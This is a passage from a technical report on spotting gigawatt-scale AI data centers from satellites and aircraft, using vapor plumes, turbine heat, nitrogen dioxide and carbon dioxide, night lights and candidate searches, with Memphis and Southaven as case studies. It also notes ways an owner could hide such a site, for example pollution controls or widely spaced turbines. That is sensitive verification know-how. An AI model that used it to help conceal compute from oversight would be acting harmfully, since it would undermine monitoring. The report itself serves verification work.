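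The Federation of American Scientists did a similar comparison at Colossus. Epoch AI's calculations gave roughly 200–500 MW for the site, against a published capacity of 300 MW. The Federation also noticed that a new substation, where transformers reduce the voltage of grid power, was about the same size as a neighboring one with a planned capacity of 150 MW. It inferred that the new one could supply about as much, which matched the local utility's announcements. At an off-grid site, the transformers that connect the generators to the data center could be used to estimate capacity in the same way.

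These calculations don't identify the chips, so Epoch AI infers their type from who owns the data center and when it opened, then divides the IT power by the power each chip needs. Someone who didn't know the owner could use the same images to estimate megawatts but would have to guess the computing capacity.

### Vapor plumes as a sign of operation

Unlike most equipment, a wet cooling tower can look different when it is running, because the water vapor it releases may condense into a visible plume. Whether it does depends on the outside air that mixes with it. Suppose saturated air leaves the tower at 35 °C and mixes with an equal amount of outside air at 5 °C and 80% humidity. The mixture, at about 20 °C, contains about a third more vapor than it can hold, so the excess condenses into a white cloud. If the outside air is at 35 °C and 20% humidity, mixing in the same proportions produces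 air that is only 60% saturated, and nothing condenses.

Analysts have long used vapor to judge whether a plant is running, as in the Corona pictures of Seversk's cooling towers. More recently, Kobayashi (2026), in *Satellite Image Analysis*, concluded that China's new plant for reprocessing spent nuclear fuel in Gansu Province had likely begun operating. The conclusion is based on images since January 2026 that show regular steam from the equipment beside the plant. The first stage of reprocessing dissolves the fuel in nitric acid at about 90 °C, so the plant needs boilers. Engineers also run boilers to test a plant before it opens, but several months of regular steam make testing a less likely explanation. Kobayashi could not publish any images showing the steam because of restrictions on them, so readers cannot check this evidence.

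Climate TRACE, a coalition that estimates greenhouse-gas emissions, has automated this kind of judgment. *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues, 2025) describes its dataset, which covers individual power plants worldwide and is updated monthly with a two-month lag. *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* (2024) explains how some of the power-plant figures are estimated from these plumes.

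The researchers looked for plumes from natural-draft cooling towers, the tall curved kind without fans, and from smokestacks with wet scrubbers, which remove sulfur by spraying the exhaust and leave it saturated with water. They matched images from Landsat 8, Sentinel-2 and the PlanetScope satellites, which pass over daily, to hourly records of how much electricity each plant generated. They then trained software to estimate, from small patches of each image around the towers and stacks, whether the plant was on and what share of its capacity it was using. A further model combined these estimates into an average for the previous 30 days.

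Weather limited the method, so the researchers discarded images of scrubber stacks taken at 32 °C or above, at 24 °C or above with humidity of 36% or less, or at 14 °C or above with humidity of 26% or less. They did not apply these limits to cooling-tower plumes because those are larger.

| Test | Cooling towers | Scrubber stacks |
|---|---|---|
| On or off, PlanetScope and Sentinel-2 (1 is perfect, 0.5 is always answering "on") | 0.93–0.96 | 0.84–0.90 |
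| Typical error in share of capacity, one image | 0.20–0.22 | 0.26–0.30 |

These scores come from plants that were left out of training but met the same strict selection rules. On other plants with cooling towers, including some smaller ones and some with mixed cooling types, the on-or-off score fell to 0.74–0.78. At three Turkish plants with scrubbers, the software underestimated output by 30–41% of capacity. Averaging over 30 days reduced the typical error to 0.15–0.20 of capacity in almost all the tests. For a 1 GW plant, that is still 150–200 MW, about the difference between running at 600 MW and at 800 MW.

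The satellites used in the study all pass in the morning, so the software can misjudge the output of a plant that runs mainly in the evening. That would matter less for a plant that supplies a data center, which runs day and night. But the software underestimated output in Australia, possibly because plants there generally run harder than those in the rest of the training set. A plant that supplies a busy data center might run harder still, so the software might underestimate its output too.

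A gas-powered site would probably produce no useful plume. Dry coolers add no water to the warm air they release. The exhaust of a simple-cycle turbine does contain vapor from the burning gas, but it starts so hot that it mixes with a lot of outside air before it cools, so the vapor is unlikely to condense except in severe cold. The plume researchers trained their software only on plants where coal made up at least half the capacity. *Characterization of Industrial Smoke Plumes from Remote Sensing Data* (2020) reports software that detected active industrial smoke plumes with 94.3% accuracy, but it would be little help here because gas burns too cleanly to produce much smoke.

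### How many turbines were running in Memphis

It is harder to establish that equipment is running than that it is present, as a dispute over xAI's gas turbines shows. In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, published aerial photographs of the 35 turbines at Colossus. The company had applied for permits for only 15. Memphis mayor Paul Young claimed in mid-April that only 15 were in use, 512 Pixels reports. HackSignal's *Environmental Group Exposes xAI's Hidden Pollution* reports that others claimed the company was just storing more than half of them.

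The photographs could not show whether the turbines were running, because a stored turbine looks much like a running one. The law center therefore obtained thermal images, and Willison notes that they showed 33 turbines giving off heat. Gillies says in *Inside the reporting* that the group had flown a photographer over the site with a handheld thermal camera.

The images are strong evidence against the mayor's figure. A turbine stays warm after it stops, so a few of the 33 might have recently shut down, but that could hardly explain 18 extra hot machines. Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* later described the turbines as temporary and said about half of the operating ones would keep running until a second grid connection was ready.

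The two sides also disagreed about whether the turbines needed permits. Willison quotes a defense of xAI which said that temporary sources needed no permit for up to 364 days, and county officials agreed that the turbines were exempt. The county permitted 15 turbines in July 2025, when *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* reported 24 on the site. By October 19, the Federation of American Scientists could count only 12 in a satellite image, enough to show that the company was within its limit. Satellite images could also have revealed the 35 turbines in April, but determining how many were running would have required detecting their heat.

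SatVu had no working satellite at the time, but its HotSat-2 could probably make the count today. The 3-meter stack opening in the earlier example would fill more than half of one pixel, and at 4 micrometers the hot walls inside emit about 1,100 times as much radiation as the ground, compared with 19 times at 10 micrometers. Silencers or closely spaced stacks could still make the count wrong.

In late January 2026, a reporter from the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight launched a thermal drone from a neighbor's backyard at Southaven because fences and trees hid the turbines from the ground. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that 15 of the 27 turbines were running, a count that Gillies says three outside experts helped confirm. Public records showed that at least 18 had run since November, so the single flight gave a correct count for that moment but missed some of the turbines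 in service. Mississippi regulators did not deny that the turbines were running. They argued that trailer-mounted turbines did not need permits, although the federal Environmental Protection Agency had just restated that they did.

Written records then revealed more than the published images had. In July 2026, Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* used emails between regulators and xAI's consultants to show that the company had installed 59 turbines for Colossus 2, about twice the number it had acknowledged. Fifty-seven were in Southaven, and two were at another site that Reuters could not locate. Novaknown reports that 69 temporary turbines were operating at Southaven in July. The two counts may refer to different dates, or one may be wrong.

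A rival state could not have used the same methods. Low-level flights need permission to enter a country's airspace, and the emails became public through an American records law. Even Epoch AI, which relies mainly on satellites, sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to tell when a data center has started operating.

### Construction appears first

Ordinary images are much more informative before a site opens, because construction changes the ground over a wide area and takes a long time. Among the projects tracked in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of total power ranged from one year to 3.6 years. Sentinel-2 passes over a given place every five days. If one pass in three is clear, an observer would get about 24 usable images of the fastest project and nearly 90 of the slowest.

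The Federation of American Scientists checked announcements by the developer Khazna against such images at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024, Khazna announced a data center there with 20 halls of 5 MW each. An image from May 2024 already showed two fenced construction yards. Images also supported Khazna's statement that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth. A sharper image a month later showed that the line was a new road.

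On April 21, 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. The Federation judged this inaccurate because an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations. That image is weak evidence by itself because it was taken 18 days before the announcement. Later images are more convincing. They show foundation work continuing in May and June and a steel frame only nearing completion in August. The Federation allows that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". Khazna had promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it was giving a date of December 2026 for the first phase, which fits the images much better.

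The Federation lists the visible stages of construction as clearing, foundations, steel frame, roof, outer walls and finally cooling and electrical equipment. It suggests that images taken before the roof goes on could show how many rows of computers the building will hold. Once these stages are complete, little changes outside except the vehicles in the parking lot. High-resolution images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, which is a lot for a local campaign group but little for a government watching a few suspicious sites.

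Construction images can also support forecasts. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of total power in February 2026. By mid-June the site had an estimated 946 MW of IT power, which implies at least 1.1 GW in total, so it passed 1 GW at most four months later than projected. Epoch AI bases its timelines on permits and company statements as well as images.

How much warning an observer gets depends on the power source. Reactors take years to build, and 80 square kilometers of solar panels would also take time to install. Trailer-mounted turbines need little construction on site. xAI brought its first 27 turbines to Southaven in late 2025 and was running many of them by November. An observer who checked the site only every few months could have missed their arrival, though the data center they served had been under construction since February.

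A finished building is poor evidence that a plant has started. Construction of the new reprocessing complex in Gansu began in 2015, and builders were installing equipment in its first plant by February 2020. That plant was physically complete in 2024, but the regular steam that Kobayashi took as a sign of operation did not appear until January 2026.

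## What exhaust gases and night lights add

A gas-fired plant always releases carbon dioxide when it runs, even if it has no visible plume, as is the case with most simple-cycle turbines. Its flames also produce nitrogen oxides, including nitrogen dioxide. Satellites can measure both carbon dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, and in 2026 two research teams used nitrogen dioxide to monitor the turbines that power Colossus 2. Whether this method would reveal a hidden site depends heavily on how thoroughly the owner cleans the exhaust.

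### What a gigawatt of turbines emits

At 36% efficiency, turbines that deliver 1 GW burn about 2.8 GW of fuel. Natural gas is mostly methane, which releases 55.5 megajoules per kilogram, so the plant burns about 50 kilograms a second. Each kilogram of methane becomes 2.75 kilograms of carbon dioxide:

50 kg/s × 2.75 × 3,600 s/h = 495 tonnes an hour

Heavier hydrocarbons in real gas bring this to about 500 tonnes an hour, or 4.4 million tonnes a year at full load. Turbines with the average US efficiency of 31% would emit about 580 tonnes an hour, and an efficient combined-cycle plant about 330.

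WPLN's *This data center rivals TVA's largest coal plant for climate pollution* compares xAI's Mississippi turbines with a plant that emitted 9.4 million tons of greenhouse gases in 2023. The turbines had a combined capacity of about 1.8 GW by July 2026. At full output they would emit about 8 million tonnes a year, so the comparison holds only if they run close to full output all year.

Nitrogen oxides form when a flame is hot enough to make the nitrogen and oxygen in air combine. Regulators limit them in parts per million (ppm) of dry exhaust, adjusted to a standard oxygen content of 15%. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that American rules allow temporary gas turbines up to 25 ppm. A 1 GW plant releases about 2,300 cubic meters of such exhaust a second. At 25 ppm, that contains about 0.06 cubic meters of nitrogen oxides, which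 weigh 0.11 kilograms, so the plant emits about 400 kilograms an hour.

Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) removes most of the nitrogen oxides. The operator injects ammonia into the exhaust and passes the mixture over a catalyst, which turns the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. At 2.5 ppm, the same plant emits about 0.011 kilograms a second, or 40 kilograms an hour. These figures agree well with Qiang and colleagues' inventory for the Colossus 2 turbines, which works out at 460 kilograms an hour per gigawatt without SCR and 40 with it.

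### From sunlight to an emission rate

Sunlight crosses the atmosphere twice, on its way down and after reflecting off the ground, before a gas-measuring spectrometer records it. Nitrogen dioxide absorbs some of the blue light along the way. At one wavelength, the light that remains is

*I* = *I*₀ exp(−*σS*)

where *I*₀ is the brightness without the gas, *σ* is how strongly each molecule absorbs and *S* is the slant column, the number of molecules along the light's path per unit area. A column of 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimeter absorbs only about a tenth of a percent of the light. A dark field would change the brightness far more than that, so the software looks for the gas's characteristic pattern of strong and weak absorption across neighboring wavelengths.

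*Capability demonstration of a JEDI-based system for TEMPO assimilation* (2025) outlines the next step for TROPOMI, which is to divide the slant column by an "air mass factor" to get the vertical column, the amount of gas directly above each patch of ground. The factor depends on the height of the gas, which the satellite does not measure, so the software takes the height from a global model of the atmosphere. The model does not include newly built power plants, so estimates of the gas near them tend to be too low.

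To get an emission rate, an analyst also needs the wind. Imagine a line across the plume some distance downwind. The gas that crosses it each second is

*Q* = *U* ∫ Δ*V* d*y*

where *U* is the wind speed, Δ*V* is the column in excess of the background and *y* is the distance along the line. If the plant emits steadily and little gas is lost on the way, *Q* equals the emission rate. An error of 20% in the wind speed causes an error of 20% in the result.

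A correction is also needed because fresh exhaust contains nitric oxide, which TROPOMI does not measure and which turns into nitrogen dioxide when it reacts with ozone. Beirle, Borger and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Improved catalog of NOx point source emissions (version 2)* that the total of the two gases is typically 1.38 times the nitrogen dioxide alone.

Running the formula backwards predicts the signal's strength. With a 3-meter-per-second wind and a plume 5 kilometers wide, the 25 ppm plant would add about 7 × 10¹⁵ molecules of nitrogen dioxide per square centimeter. The average within 10 kilometers of the Colossus 2 power plant was 2.2 × 10¹⁵ before the turbines started, so the plume would roughly quadruple it. With SCR, the plume would raise that average by only about a third, which is hard to distinguish from the daily variation in a city's air.

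### How small a source TROPOMI can find

Beirle and colleagues used TROPOMI to search almost the whole world without a list of places to check. For each pixel, they multiplied the wind by the slope of the nitrogen dioxide column along the wind:

*A* = **w** · ∇*V*

Over a city's general haze, about as much gas blows into a pixel as out of it, so *A* averages close to zero. At a smokestack, the gas column rises sharply from upwind to downwind. Averaging *A* over three and a half years turns each strong source into a sharp peak. An earlier version of the catalog located sources to within about 2–3 kilometers.

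The search found 1,139 sources. Most match known power plants, and others are cement works, metal smelters, industrial areas and medium-sized cities. The researchers' list of fuel-burning plants with a capacity of at least 100 MW has 4,741 entries, so more than three-quarters of them would be missing from the catalog even if every source in it were a single power plant. The catalog's emission estimates agreed with official German and American figures to within 20% on average.

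In 2019, Beirle's group put TROPOMI's detection limit at about 0.11 kilograms a second, or 0.03 in ideal conditions, such as a bright desert with little cloud. A gigawatt of turbines at 25 ppm emits almost exactly the ordinary limit, well above the limit for ideal conditions. With SCR, the same turbines emit about a third of that lower limit.

The search also needs sunlight. Beirle and colleagues discarded measurements taken with the sun less than 25 degrees above the horizon. At 70 degrees north, that leaves usable measurements only from roughly April to early September, so a site in the high Arctic could run unobserved for more than half the year.

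### A faint signal at Colossus, a strong one at Colossus 2

The first attempt to detect xAI's exhaust from orbit gave an ambiguous result. Joshua Fu and Zhixu Sun of the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, analyzed the air around the original Colossus site at a magazine's request, as TIME's *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* reports. They used TROPOMI and TEMPO, an American instrument that measures nitrogen dioxide over North America every daylight hour. After removing cloudy scenes and outliers and adjusting for weather, they compared the periods before and after June 2024.

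Average nitrogen dioxide in South Memphis rose by 3%. The peak, meaning the highest hourly value, rose by 79% immediately around the data center and by 9% in nearby Boxtown. The peak is an unreliable measure because a single still afternoon can set it, and because it tends to rise as the record gets longer. TEMPO began observing only in August 2023, so the earlier period was at most ten months long and probably shorter than the later one.

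Fu and Sun thought that the Allen gas plant next door, which was running more, had contributed to the change along with the turbines, and that traffic might have too. Some of Allen's extra exhaust may have come from powering the same chips, because its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), had allocated 150 MW to xAI. TIME does not mention a comparison with similar places that had no data center, so the 3% change is weak evidence that the satellites detected the turbines at all.

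The evidence from Colossus 2 is much better. Qiang and colleagues compared nitrogen dioxide within 5 kilometers of the turbines with a reference area 10 to 20 kilometers away. They matched each TEMPO scan from 2026 with scans from the same hour and date in the two previous years. From April to July, the difference between the two areas grew by 1.10 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimeter, equal to about half the earlier average near the site. None of 15 other cities in the same scans showed a significant increase. In TROPOMI data, the change was the most anomalous among 656 American urban locations.

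The pattern of the extra gas is also consistent with turbine exhaust. The gas lay downwind and fell by half within about 4 kilometers. It was strongest in weak winds, which let exhaust build up, and it increased as the number of turbines grew. Construction did not produce the effect, either at the site before the turbines arrived or at a large data center campus in Louisiana.

Qiang and colleagues then searched the contiguous United States for lasting increases without giving the software the site's location. For August and September, the site ranked first among 227,072 grid cells. For spring, it ranked first or second in every version of the search, behind only a Colorado wildfire when it came second. The researchers knew which result they hoped for, but the ranking shows that a large fleet without SCR can stand out in a nationwide search.

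The increase took months to detect. The first turbines arrived in August 2025, and the increase stayed small while the fleet was below 0.7 GW. Qiang and colleagues added the 2026 data month by month, and the increase first became statistically clear in May. The other team detected a plume earlier, in December 2025, by rotating each scan so that the wind always blew in the same direction and then averaging two weeks of scans. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, which adds the faint plumes together while random noise partly cancels.

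### A fourfold disagreement about emissions

The two teams agree that the turbines are visible but disagree on how much they emit. Gauld and colleagues estimate an average of 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour after February 2026, with an error of about 165. Qiang and colleagues use 216 kilograms an hour for April to July.

The higher number comes from the satellite. Gauld and colleagues applied the crosswind formula to their averaged plumes, then tested the method on seven power plants with instruments in their stacks. The results were too low by a factor of 1.78, so they multiplied the Colossus 2 figure by 1.78. The lower number is an engineering estimate based on records of which turbines ran and on emission factors for each turbine model. Qiang and colleagues checked those factors against tests of similar machines. They also calculated emissions from the amount of gas delivered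 to the site, which gave 181–309 kilograms an hour for mid-July to September.

Even without the correction, the satellite figure is about 490 kilograms an hour, more than twice the engineering estimate. Either the turbines pollute far more per unit of fuel than the tested ones, or the satellite method overestimates emissions at this site, where it has to subtract a city's pollution. Continuous measurements in the stacks would show which explanation is right, but Mississippi does not require them for the temporary turbines.

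The disagreement also affects the estimate of TEMPO's detection limit. Qiang and colleagues put the limit at about 100 kilograms an hour, or 150 for a reliable detection. They reasoned that the measured increase would still have been statistically clear at 47% of its size, and took 47% of 216 kilograms an hour. If the fleet really emitted 870 kilograms an hour, the same reasoning gives about 410. It is safer to state the limit as capacity, which doesn't depend on which team is right about the emissions. The site had an average of about 930 MW of turbines without SCR after February, so TEMPO's limit there would be roughly 440 MW of such turbines. The original Colossus fleet had a capacity of about 420 MW, which may help explain why Fu and Sun found so little change in the average.

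### How pollution controls hide a plant

Fourteen of the temporary turbines at Colossus 2 have selective catalytic reduction (SCR). According to the engineering inventory, they generated 22% of the electricity from April to July and emitted about 2% of the nitrogen oxides. A utility's combined-cycle plant about 1.5 kilometers away emits around 20 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, too little for either team to mistake it for the new source.

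The permit for the site's permanent plant, which has 41 turbines with SCR, implies maximum emissions of about 47 kilograms an hour, an amount Gauld and colleagues say their analysis could not detect. The nitrogen dioxide should therefore fade when the permanent turbines replace the temporary ones, even if the site generates just as much electricity. An observer who relied on this gas alone could wrongly conclude that the plant had shut down.

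Qiang and colleagues estimate that SCR on new turbines costs $13,100–14,300 per tonne of nitrogen oxides removed. For a gigawatt of turbines running all year, that comes to about $50 million, less than 1% of the revenue an AI site of that size might bring in. An owner might install SCR simply to meet ordinary air-quality rules, and it would remove the trace that satellites find most easily.

Nitrogen dioxide is a poor measure of how much power a plant generates, because emissions per megawatt-hour differ more than tenfold between turbines with and without SCR. An analyst can use the gas to show that something is burning fuel, but would have to know the equipment to estimate the megawatts.

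### Carbon dioxide is harder to see

Carbon dioxide is a much better measure of power than nitrogen oxides, but a plume of it is harder to detect against the background. SCR does not remove carbon dioxide, and a gigawatt of gas-fired generation emits between about 330 and 580 tonnes of it an hour, depending only on efficiency. Nitrogen oxides last for hours in the air, so there is little of them away from a source, whereas carbon dioxide accumulates for centuries, and about 6.6 kilograms of it already lies above every square meter of ground. In the earlier example, the 5-kilometer-wide plume that would quadruple the nitrogen dioxide would raise the carbon dioxide by only about 0.14%.

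NASA's OCO-2 and OCO-3 measure carbon dioxide very precisely, but their pixels are more than a kilometer across. Duren, Cusworth and colleagues write in *The Carbon Mapper emissions monitoring system* (2025) that such instruments can only sometimes detect individual sources, generally those emitting more than 1,600 tonnes an hour. A gigawatt of turbines emits less than a third of that.

Smaller pixels help because a plume is narrow and concentrated near the stack. Where the same plume is only 100 meters wide, it raises the column by about 7%. In November 2023 the Canadian company GHGSat launched a satellite with pixels of 25 to 50 meters, which it hoped would detect sources of about 100 tonnes an hour. McKeever, Deslières and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and quantification of CH4 and CO2 emissions at the facility scale*, report that the limit was actually 500–1,500 tonnes an hour, depending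 on the site. Their explanations include water vapor and particles in the exhaust, tall stacks whose plumes cast shadows, and emissions split between several stacks.

An assessment for the European Space Agency confirms that the satellite often misses power plants. Martella and Mevi (2026), in *[GHGSat/ C-10 Vanguard CO2] Quality Assessment Summary*, examined 236 observations, almost all of American plants, and found a definite detection in 34, or about one in seven. The rate depends on the size and output of the plants as well as on the instrument. The satellite returns about every 14 days. If one pass in three is clear and one clear image in seven shows a plume, an observer would detect a plume about every ten months.

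Tanager-1, built by the company Planet Labs for the nonprofit Carbon Mapper, should do far better. Duren and colleagues predict a detection limit of 10–20 tonnes an hour when the ground reflects a quarter of the sunlight, the sun is halfway up the sky and the wind blows at 3 meters a second. A gigawatt of turbines emits at least 25 times that. NASA JPL's *Tanager-1 First Methane and Carbon Dioxide Plume Detections* shows a carbon dioxide plume about 3 kilometers long from a coal plant at Kendal, South Africa, with a preliminary estimate of 600 tonnes an hour. The source is close in size to those this report considers, but its emissions are too far above the predicted limit to test it.

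Splitting the exhaust among many turbines could reduce Tanager's margin. Forty-one equal turbines would each emit about 12 tonnes an hour, which is within the predicted range of the satellite's detection limit. If the turbines stand close together, their plumes merge into one that Tanager can detect, but if the owner spread them over several kilometers, they would appear as many faint sources.

| Instrument | Gas | Pixel size | Published or estimated limit | Emissions from 1 GW of simple-cycle turbines |
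|---|---|---|---|---|
| TROPOMI | Nitrogen dioxide | 5.5 × 3.5 km | 400 kg/h (110 in ideal conditions) | 400 kg/h, or 40 with SCR |
| TEMPO | Nitrogen dioxide | about 2 × 4.5 km | 100–410 kg/h | 400 kg/h, or 40 with SCR |
| OCO-2 and OCO-3 | Carbon dioxide | over 1 km | 1,600 t/h | 500 t/h |
| GHGSat's C10 | Carbon dioxide | 25–50 m | 500–1,500 t/h | 500 t/h |
| Tanager-1 | Carbon dioxide | 30 m | 10–20 t/h (predicted) | 500 t/h |

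*The nitrogen dioxide rows give total nitrogen oxides.*

The instruments in the table that cover the most ground are the ones that fail to detect plants with SCR. TROPOMI observes almost the whole world daily, whereas Tanager-1 images strips about 19 kilometers wide and covers at most 300,000 square kilometers a day. It would need at least a month to image an area the size of China, even without cloud. But for a known site at middle latitudes, the typical wait for a clear view is two to five days, and Duren and colleagues expect four such satellites to cut that wait to under ten hours.

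Carbon dioxide is harder to measure over the sea because water reflects very little of the infrared sunlight that the gas absorbs, except where the sun glints off the surface. Tanager can turn to follow the glint, so it can measure exhaust from an offshore plant, but only when the sun, water and satellite line up.

### Lights and flames at night

These spectrometers need sunlight, but VIIRS, the night-light sensor, is useful after dark. It passes over most places at about 1:30 a.m. and records light at wavelengths of 0.5 to 0.9 micrometers. If a 100-watt floodlight emits 40 watts of light and pale ground reflects a fifth of it, then by a rough calculation a dozen such lamps would raise the brightness of one of the sensor's 750-meter pixels above the glow of the night sky. A construction camp with hundreds of lamps would therefore stand out easily in a dark region, but near Memphis it would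 make no noticeable difference.

A finished data center gives off much less light than one under construction, because its halls usually have no windows, its staff is small, and its machines can run in the dark. Night lights are therefore more likely to reveal a site while it is being built than once it is running. A search for night lights would also pick up oil platforms, mines and fishing fleets.

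VIIRS can also detect flames with its infrared bands, which is how Nightfire catalogs gas flares. At a wavelength of 1.6 micrometers, ground at ordinary temperatures emits almost nothing, so any bright spot at night must be very hot or artificially lit. Offshore platforms and oil fields that flare gas stand out.

A gas turbine burns its fuel inside a metal casing, so a satellite can't see the flame. It might see the inside walls of the exhaust stack, which are at perhaps 450 °C. At a wavelength of 1.6 micrometers, a flare at 1,500 °C emits about 1,600 times as much per square meter as those walls do. If each stack opening at the permanent Southaven plant were 3 meters wide, all 41 stacks together would be as bright as about 0.2 square meters of flame. That is probably near or below the limit of what Nightfire can reliably detect.

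The contrast is better at 4 micrometers, where VIIRS also has bands. If all 41 openings faced the satellite within a single pixel, the pixel would appear about 11 °C warmer, which would be easy to notice. But VIIRS usually views a site at an angle, which hides much of each opening, and silencers or SCR equipment may block more of it. Southaven would be a good place to test this, because regulators' records give the arrival dates of the temporary turbines.

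The disappearance of gas flares could also point to a site. Oil companies often burn off gas when they have no pipeline to carry it to buyers, and an off-grid data center could use that gas instead. But generating a gigawatt takes about 2 billion cubic meters of gas a year, more than a single flare normally burns, so the owner would have to gather gas from several. If several neighboring flares went out while the field kept producing oil, an analyst would have reason to look for a new pipeline or power plant.

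### Power without exhaust

Gas measurements would not find a site powered by reactors, solar panels or wind turbines. Occasional tests of backup diesel generators would be far too small and brief to detect. A gigawatt of fuel cells at 53% efficiency would emit about 340 tonnes of carbon dioxide an hour but almost no nitrogen oxides, because nothing burns. TROPOMI would probably miss the fuel cells, but Tanager could still detect their carbon dioxide unless the exhaust left through thousands of small outlets spread over a wide area.

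When an analyst has other evidence of a working power plant, the absence of exhaust can help identify its type. Suppose thermal images show a large plume of warm water at a remote coastal site with no power lines. If several clear Tanager images show no carbon dioxide plume, a gigawatt gas plant is very unlikely, and a reactor is the obvious alternative. A lack of nitrogen dioxide would not justify the same conclusion, because a gas plant with SCR might emit too little to detect.

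## Can an unknown site be found and told apart from other industry?

A gigawatt site is large enough to see easily in satellite images. A campus the size of Abilene fills 35,000 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image. An unknown site is still hard to find because many other places are also large, warm and busy, and an analyst has to decide which of them to examine more closely.

### A long list of candidates

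A sensible search starts with free or cheap images and uses sharp commercial ones only where something looks suspicious. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometers, so photographing the whole country once would take 96,000 commercial images if each covered 100 square kilometers. At $1,000 per image, that would cost almost $100 million.

Cloud can delay that first step by weeks, but building a gigawatt site takes far longer. If one pass in three is clear, as in the earlier examples, and each pass is independent of the last, the chance that Sentinel-2 gets no clear view in six passes, or 30 days, is (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. For the two Landsat satellites together it is about 20%. Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg, two political scientists writing for Good Authority in 2021, cite a claim by Planet Labs that its more than 200 satellites photographed all the world's land every day. At that rate,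 a month without a clear view would almost never happen. The true chances of getting no clear view are higher than these estimates, because real cloud can linger from one pass to the next.

The number of candidate sites is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a country has 100,000 industrial sites and a search program wrongly flags 1% of them as possible data centers, producing 1,000 false alarms. An independent second test with the same error rate would reduce these to 10.

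Suppose that one of the 100,000 is a hidden data center, and that each test recognizes a real one 90% of the time. Both will recognize it 81% of the time. An analyst who picks one of the roughly 11 remaining sites has about a one-in-13 chance of picking the right one. Those odds easily justify buying another image but not making an accusation.

The second test helps this much only if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. A program that counts air coolers might misclassify a factory with hundreds of them as a power plant, and the same coolers would also look warm in a thermal image. If a fifth of the first test's false alarms also passed the second, 200 would remain instead of 10. Checking for high-voltage lines or for tankers at a jetty is a more useful second test because it depends on different features of the site.

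Analysts can also shorten the list by checking only new sites. If 3% of the country's industrial sites are less than a year old, there are 3,000 to check. The first of the same two tests would leave 30 false alarms, and the second would leave fewer than one on average. This approach would miss a data center that moved into an old factory, although the owner would still have to add cooling equipment and a power plant.

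Frequent images are more useful for examining a short list of suspected sites than for searching through a long one. Haddal, Ohlinger and colleagues, in *Detection via Persistence*, describe a trial in May 2018 by Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, and the satellite company BlackSky. For two weeks they ordered images from seven satellite companies of one industrial plant under construction, and received 26, including six taken within 25 hours. Fewer than 50 images, including some older ones, showed thousands of changes in the parking lots, storage yards and living quarters, and the team analyzed only a fraction of these changes. The images did reveal where buses dropped off and collected workers. But Haddal and colleagues knew what the plant was before they began, and they caution that analysts need specialist training to tell nuclear facilities from ordinary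 industry.

### A program that recognizes data centers

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that classifies whether a site is a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center in its sample with a capacity above 10 MW and missed the only four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Their view that satellites are reliable above about 10 MW is based mainly on this result.

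They also give a physical reason for the threshold. A 10 MW data center can fit in about 2,000 square meters but needs large cooling towers or chillers. In a US government survey, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual. At 1 MW, a data center can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and at 0.1 MW it fits in a shipping container with an ordinary air conditioner.

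A gigawatt site is 100 times larger than the threshold, but there is too little evidence to be certain that such a program would find one. A program that finds 30 sites out of 30 could still have a true miss rate of about one in ten, because the sample is small. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centers, which determines how long a search list would be. As they acknowledge, the threshold comes from a single open study. Nobody has tested the program on sites whose owners were hiding them, or on sites at sea.

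### How much open researchers have found

The best measure of what outsiders can find is the share of the world's AI computing capacity in Epoch AI's database. In November 2025, Epoch AI listed 13 large American data centers with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15% of the total that chipmakers had delivered. By September 2026, the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of world capacity. In late November, it listed 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power. The estimated share for December 3, 2026 is 46%, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%.

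The range is wide because nobody knows the total exactly. Epoch AI estimates it from chip sales. Investigators can use sales records to tell that capacity is missing from the map, even if they can't tell where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten use an earlier version of the same data, in which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If all of those were H100s, they would draw about a gigawatt. On those figures, the missing chips could have filled perhaps one hidden site of the size considered here, and only if nearly all of them were in it.

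Most of Epoch AI's finds begin with a tip. For example, The New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. Epoch AI then searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land and compared the buildings on it with a known Amazon data center in Indiana. The county covers about 1,900 square kilometers. China is about 5,000 times as large, and a secret project there might not resemble Amazon's data centers.

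Some data centers are found by accident. Epoch AI was looking for one of Meta's sites in New Albany, Ohio, when it came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft in the same business park. Data centers tend to cluster where there is power and fiber-optic cable, so searching near known ones is a good way to find more. There is less reason to build an off-grid site near the others.

Coverage is also very uneven, with only three of the 86 sites in China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization of Epoch AI's data, attributes this to the limits of open sources rather than to where companies are building.

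### Searching empty country

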